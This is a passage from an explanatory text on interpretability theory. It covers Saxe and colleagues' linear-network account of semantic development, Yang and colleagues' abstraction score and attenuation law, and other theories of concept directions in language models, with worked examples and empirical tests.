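Unity may also increase during training, as it did for BLOOM's grammatical features in different languages. Kumar and colleagues thought more data might produce this kind of unification, at least for something as common as grammar. They expect the worst fragmentation in subjects with little training data, which the grammar experiments did not cover.

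## Mathematical theories of how concepts form

Experiments can show that a network learned one concept before another, or that a concept has the same direction in two contexts, but they rarely show why. Some researchers therefore study networks simple enough to let them calculate the whole course of training on paper. Their theories mainly address which concepts a network learns first and when a concept gets a single direction.

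### A network with only linear layers

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) wrote *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* to explain a result from earlier simulations. A network that learned the properties of animals and plants first separated animals from plants in its activations, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Children also seem to learn broad distinctions first. The simulations did not show what in the data or the network caused this order.

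To find out, Saxe and colleagues removed nonlinear steps such as the ReLU. Their network receives an item, such as "canary", and predicts its properties, such as "can fly", using one hidden layer:

h = W₁x

ŷ = W₂h

Here x is the item, h the hidden layer and ŷ the list of predicted properties. A single linear layer could compute anything that two can, because W₂W₁ is just another table of weights. But two layers learn differently from one, because the effect of changing a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other.

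What the network learns depends on a table that records which items have which properties. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits this table into patterns. Each pattern links a contrast between items to a contrast between properties. For example, one pattern might link the contrast between animals and plants to the contrast between moving and having roots. Each pattern's strength measures how much of the table it accounts for.

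Saxe and colleagues use a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as a small example. Suppose all four share six properties, the two animals share three more, the two plants share another three, and each item has two of its own. To find the strength of the contrast between animals and plants, give each animal a weight of ½ and each plant −½, and add up the weights of the items that have each property. The six properties that belong to one group get totals of 1 or −1, the eight individual ones get ½ or −½, and the rest get 0. The strength is the square root of the sum of the squared totals:

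√(6 × 1² + 8 × ½²) = √8

The same calculation gives √32 for what all four items have in common, and √2 each for canary against salmon and oak against rose. The strengths are therefore in the ratio 4:2:1. Broad patterns are stronger here because they involve more items and more properties.

### Why learning follows an S-shaped curve

Each pattern now develops independently, and its growth takes four steps to derive:

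1. The first layer passes on a pattern with strength c and the second with strength d. The network as a whole has learned it to the degree a = c × d.
2. Training changes each layer in proportion to the remaining error, s − a, and to the strength of the other layer: τ dc/dt = d(s − a) and τ dd/dt = c(s − a). Here s is the pattern's strength in the data, and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate.
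3. If both layers start with small weights, c and d stay nearly equal. The product then grows as τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).
4. The solution, starting from a small value a₀, is a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)].

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because little error remains. In between it is fast, which gives the curve its S shape. The network has learned half of the pattern at

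t = (τ / 2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

so the time is roughly inverse to the strength. With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.01, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 give halfway times of 0.75, 1.32 and 2.30. The table shows how much of each pattern the network has learned at later times. The last row gives its prediction for whether a salmon can fly, on a scale where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
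|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share (strength 4) | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animals against plants (strength 2) | 22% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Canary against salmon (strength 1) | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% |
| "A salmon can fly" | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

During training, the network comes to partly predict that salmon fly, although no training example shows this. The canary, the only item that flies, is one of the four items and one of the two animals, so the first two patterns each raise the prediction for every animal by up to 0.25. The third pattern lowers the prediction for the salmon by up to 0.5, but the network learns that pattern last. Saxe and colleagues compare this error with children's claim that worms have bones, which the children can't have learned from experience.

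A single-layer network does not learn in stages or develop false beliefs. Its weights change in proportion to the error alone, τ db/dt = s − b, so by t = τ it has learned 63% of every pattern, regardless of the pattern's strength. The stages arise in a two-layer network because each layer's learning depends on the other layer.

### Strong patterns before weak ones

Saxe and colleagues show that broad distinctions are also stronger in data from a simple model of evolution, in which properties pass down a family tree and occasionally change along a branch. But they also give examples where the strongest distinction is between groups in the middle of a tree, because those groups are especially unlike one another. They suggest this might help explain why people are quicker to call something a "bird" than an "animal" or a "robin".

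So the theory predicts that networks learn strong patterns first, and these need not be the broad ones. In language models, features for word pieces often formed before features for grammatical classes. That looks like the opposite of the order for animals and plants, but a common word piece may be a strong clue to the next token, which would fit the theory. To test this properly, researchers would have to measure how strong the patterns are in the training text. The theory fits more easily with the image generator that learned colour or size first, depending on which changed the picture more.

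Some categories are too weak to learn at all. Suppose a category has k items and m typical properties, in a world of N items and M properties. A typical property occurs in a member with probability p, while the background probability is q. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × km / √(NM)

The network learns nothing about the category unless its coherence, C, is above 1. With p = 1 and q = 0.5, the first factor is 1. In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category with 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1,600 / 1,265 = 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 30 of each, the coherence is 0.71, so it can't. Nobody has to specify in advance which items belong together or which properties matter, since the network learns both at once.

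The theory also suggests one reason separately trained networks can resemble each other. Two linear networks trained on the same data from small starting weights have different neurons but represent items at nearly the same distances from one another. If they start from large weights, they can give the same answers even when these distances are quite different. The distances are guaranteed to match only if both networks solve the task with the smallest possible weights.

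These results depend on slow learning, small starting weights and input items that don't overlap. They don't apply to a network that starts training with a lot of knowledge already in its weights. A linear network also can't learn more complicated kinds of context dependence, such as whether exactly one of two conditions holds. Saxe and colleagues accept that their theory covers only a small part of what people do with concepts.

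### Signal and interaction

Yang and colleagues, who include the same Andrew Saxe, use a similar linear network to study the abstraction score. They consider two concepts with two values each, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). One can always split the average activation for each of the four combinations into four parts:

average = g + s·p + c·q + s·c·r

Here s is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The signal for shape is p, the signal for colour is q, and g is common to all items. The interaction, r, makes the direction for shape depend on colour. The direction from circle to square is 2(p + r) for red items and 2(p − r) for blue ones.

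If p = (2, 0) and r = (0, 1), the two directions are (4, 2) and (4, −2), and their cosine similarity is (16 − 4) / 20 = 0.6. When p and r are at right angles, as here, the score depends only on the ratio of their squared lengths:

ν = |r|² / |p|²

score = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

In the example, ν is 1/4, which again gives 0.6. Without interaction, the score is 1.

The right angle follows from Yang and colleagues' assumption that swapping all squares with circles, or all red items with blue ones, leaves the pattern of similarities in the data unchanged. Real concepts may not have this symmetry. In the earlier example with "king" and "queen", the signal for gender is (1.25, 0.5) and the interaction is (0.25, 0). They point in similar directions, so the interaction mostly changes the length of the gender signal rather than its direction. The formula would give 0.93, but the actual score is 0.99.

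### How the score changes during training

The ratio of interaction to signal is νx for the inputs and νy for the targets, which are the right answers the network learns to produce. For instance, the target might be a list of three numbers: one for shape, one for colour, and a smaller one that depends on their combination. If the third number is 0.28 times as large as the first, νy is 0.28², or about 0.08.

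Yang and colleagues assume that the output layer is always the best possible one for the current activations, with a penalty on large output weights. The squared size λ of each part of the hidden activations then grows as

dλ/dt = 2γλ·λx·λy / (1 + γλ)²

where λx and λy are the squared sizes of the same part in the inputs and targets, and a larger γ means a weaker penalty. Late in training, γλ is large, so the right side is approximately 2λxλy / (γλ). This means that λ² grows at a constant rate proportional to λxλy, and λ itself is proportional to √(λxλy). The ratio of interaction to signal therefore approaches √(νxνy), which gives the final score:

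final score = (1 − √(νxνy)) / (1 + √(νxνy))

If νx is 0.5 and νy is 0.08, the square root of their product is 0.2 and the final score is 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67. The raw inputs would score 0.33 and the targets 0.85. If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the final score is 1. This includes ordinary classification with a separate label for each concept. Bin Wang, W. Jeffrey Johnston and Stefano Fusi had already proved that the best solution in that case has a perfect score.

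During training, the score can rise well above its final value of 0.67. While λ is small, each part grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to λxλy. In the example, the interaction grows at 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 times the rate of the signal, so when the signal has grown about 150-fold, the interaction has grown by 22%. If the network began with the same ratio of interaction to signal as the inputs, 0.5, that ratio has now fallen to about 0.004 and the score has risen from 0.33 to 0.99. Later the signal's growth slows, the interaction partly catches up, and the score falls towards 0.67.

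This is the same effect as in the theory of animals and plants, because the interaction is a weaker pattern that takes longer to learn. How high the score rises depends on the scale of the starting weights. With very small weights, the score rises close to 1 and stays there for a long time, so researchers who stop training early might never see it fall. With very large weights, it never rises much above its final value.

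The assumption about the output layer is doubtful early in training. Yang and colleagues compared their simplified procedure with ordinary training on artificial data. The two gave similar results later on, but only the simplified procedure produced an early peak in the score. In Pythia, the output layer lagged behind the activations, so this assumption probably fails in language models too.

### More layers and nonlinear neurons

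In a deeper linear network, the targets have more influence on the last hidden layer. With L hidden layers, the final ratio of interaction to signal is

ν = νx^(1/(L + 1)) × νy^(L/(L + 1))

For the same inputs and targets as before, the final score rises with depth, but never above the targets' own score:

| Hidden layers | Final score in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
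| 10 | 0.83 |
| Limit | 0.85 |

Within one network, the score also rises from layer to layer. Both effects reverse if the targets have a lower score than the inputs.

Nonlinear neurons tend to lower the score. Suppose that two neurons have these values before and after a ReLU:

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, −2) | (2, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
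| Blue circle | (−2, 2) | (0, 2) |

Before the ReLU, the direction from circle to square is (2, −2) for both colours, so the score is 1. After the ReLU, it is (2, 0) for red items and (0, −2) for blue ones, so the score is 0. Yang and colleagues proved a general version of this, which they call the attenuation law, for extremely wide networks with one hidden layer. In these networks, neither a ReLU nor the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, can raise a positive score.

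The choice of function also affects what the network learns before the nonlinear step. With the error function, the final score can be close to that of a linear network, while with a ReLU it depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. For example, if the targets have no interaction, a linear network reaches a score of 1 whatever the inputs. A ReLU network does so only if νx is at most 1, and its score approaches −1 as νx becomes very large. This result assumes that shape and colour are equally strong in the data. It helps explain why earlier work found that networks with an S-shaped function often have more abstract representations than ReLU networks.

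### How the score affects a probe

A probe for shape that learned only from red items reads the activations along the red direction. When researchers apply it to blue items, its error is approximately

error = Φ(−D × score / 2σ)

Here D is the distance between the average activations of blue squares and blue circles, σ is the spread of blue items along the probe's direction, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. If D is four times σ, the error is 2% at a score of 1 and 9% at a score of 0.67. At a score of 0 the error is 50%, which is no better than chance, and at a negative score it is higher.

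This formula closely matched the errors in a small ReLU network trained on artificial data. The formula assumes the cut-off lies halfway between the blue squares and blue circles. A probe that kept its cut-off from the red items could do worse, so a high score alone does not guarantee that a monitor will work in a new context.

### Tests on images, words and monkeys

Yang and colleagues tested several predictions on small convolutional networks. The images showed red or blue cubes and spheres, with varying size, viewing angle, and floor and wall colours. They added a chosen amount of interaction to the targets. Over 20 runs per setting, the highest score during training fell as the starting weights got larger. The final score rose with the number of layers, and in the deepest networks it also rose from layer to layer. These trends match the theory, even though the networks had ReLUs and learned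 all their weights in the ordinary way. The researchers did not claim that the formula gives the exact scores.

To test the attenuation law in larger models, they switched off a nonlinear function in one layer at a time, letting values pass through unchanged. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, this function is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Switching it off in any one layer raised the abstraction score for shape or left it about the same. In the unaltered model, the score also tended to be higher in later layers.

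They did something similar in the last layer of Gemma 4 E2B, a language model from Google. The concepts were 18 directions of translation, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 pairs of words like "man" and "hombre". The average abstraction score rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and the score rose for every concept. Probes trained on half of the pairs became slightly more accurate on the other half, from 94.4% to 95.3% on average. Accuracy fell only for French and Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

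The abstraction score rises consistently, but the practical gain is tiny. Each probe was tested on 80 words, so the average improvement is less than one word per concept, and the drop for French and Spanish is a single word. The test is also indirect, because the theorem compares activations immediately before and after a nonlinear step, while in Gemma the altered values pass through further weights before the researchers measure the score. The proof also does not cover GELU.

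The last test used existing recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. Yang and colleagues expected a later brain area, IT, to have higher abstraction scores than an earlier one, V4. They chose pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs (table legs count as limbs). The direction from boats to tables should then resemble the direction from fruits to animals.

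The scores were about 0.68 higher in IT for both concepts. A classifier trained on one pair of categories and tested on the other was 60% accurate for limbs and 66% for naturalness in IT, but only 37% and 39% in V4. Accuracy below 50% means the directions in V4 tended to point opposite ways. These results fit the prediction about depth, but they would also fit many other accounts of vision in which later areas ignore more irrelevant detail. Also, most of the V4 recordings came from one animal.

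### Other explanations of concept directions

In 2024, Yibo Jiang and colleagues attributed concept directions in language models to next-word prediction and gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights in small steps. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, a concept's directions in different contexts become perfectly parallel if training continues forever in a simplified setting. Yang and colleagues' own formula gives the same result when the inputs or the targets have no interaction. Real training always stops, so a score below 1 does not refute Jiang and colleagues' proof. It would be more of a problem if a language model's score levelled off or fell while training continued.

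Kiho Park and colleagues use an exact definition of a concept direction. Changing the concept and nothing else must always move the representation in that direction, though the distance may vary. An abstraction score of exactly 1 means the same thing. They argue that the levels of a concept hierarchy should be at right angles, in a sense they define mathematically. For example, the difference between birds and fish should be perpendicular to the direction for "animal". The patterns in the theory of the canary and the salmon are also at right angles. But random directions are nearly perpendicular too, so a right angle is convincing evidence only if a random hierarchy fails the same test.

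Liu and colleagues, who define concepts as hidden variables behind the text, prove that a language model's activation is approximately

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(z₁|x), log p(z₂|x), …] + b

Here p(z|x) is the probability of a hidden variable's possible values, given the text x, and the list includes the logarithm for every value. The matrix A gives each value its own direction. Suppose the probability that the subject is plural rises from 50% to 90%. The logarithm for "plural" then rises by 0.59 and the one for "singular" falls by 1.61. If nothing else changes, the activation moves by

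0.59 × (direction for plural) − 1.61 × (direction for singular)

The movement is the same in every text, which would explain why a concept has a consistent direction. It also allows concepts with more than two values, such as the day of the week, and their directions could form a circle.

The proof needs three conditions:

- The output weights for different tokens must be varied enough to cover every direction in the activation space.
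- The text must leave almost no doubt about the hidden variables.
- Knowing a single token must change the probabilities of the hidden variables only slightly.

The second condition is awkward for ambiguous text. In "The sheep", for example, the subject could be singular or plural. Near-certainty is also a problem, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, while real activations stay finite.

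The theory led Liu and colleagues to change the usual sparse autoencoder. If a feature stands for the logarithm of a probability, a value of 0 means that the concept is certainly present, since log 1 = 0. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, 0 means that the concept is absent. They therefore removed the ReLU and applied the sparsity penalty after approximately converting the features back into probabilities.

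To test the result, they used word pairs that differ in one concept and trained a supervised classifier for each of 27 concepts. Features from the best new version correlated with the classifiers' estimates at about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for ordinary sparse autoencoders. The models came from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and had at most 2.8 billion weights.

But the researchers used their own theorem to justify treating the classifiers' estimates as the right answer, so the comparison partly relies on what it is meant to test. In a more independent test, they trained classifiers on the features with only a few examples from each of 113 datasets. The new features often did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had a clearer advantage on eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance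 because someone had inserted random letters.

### What would count against each theory

All five explanations simplify either the network or the data, and each is most vulnerable where it does so.

| Theory | Assumption that does most of the work | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | Linear layers with small starting weights | A network that starts from small weights learns weak patterns well before strong ones |
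| Yang and colleagues | Symmetry between the values of each concept | Deeper networks end with lower scores, although the targets have a higher score than the inputs |
| Jiang and colleagues | A simplified model of text and unlimited training | The directions stop becoming more parallel, however long training continues |
| Park and colleagues | Known concepts that can change one at a time | The difference between birds and fish consistently leans towards the direction for "animal" |
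| Liu and colleagues | A list of hidden variables that the text almost determines | The same change in a concept's probability moves activations in different directions in different texts |

If the theory failed in a real language model, researchers would not necessarily know which assumption was wrong. If deeper models had lower scores, for example, the cause could be the ReLU-like functions, a lack of symmetry, or targets with more interaction than expected. Researchers can set the interaction in the targets when they use images of cubes and spheres, but for next-word prediction they would have to estimate it from text, after deciding which words differ in only one concept.
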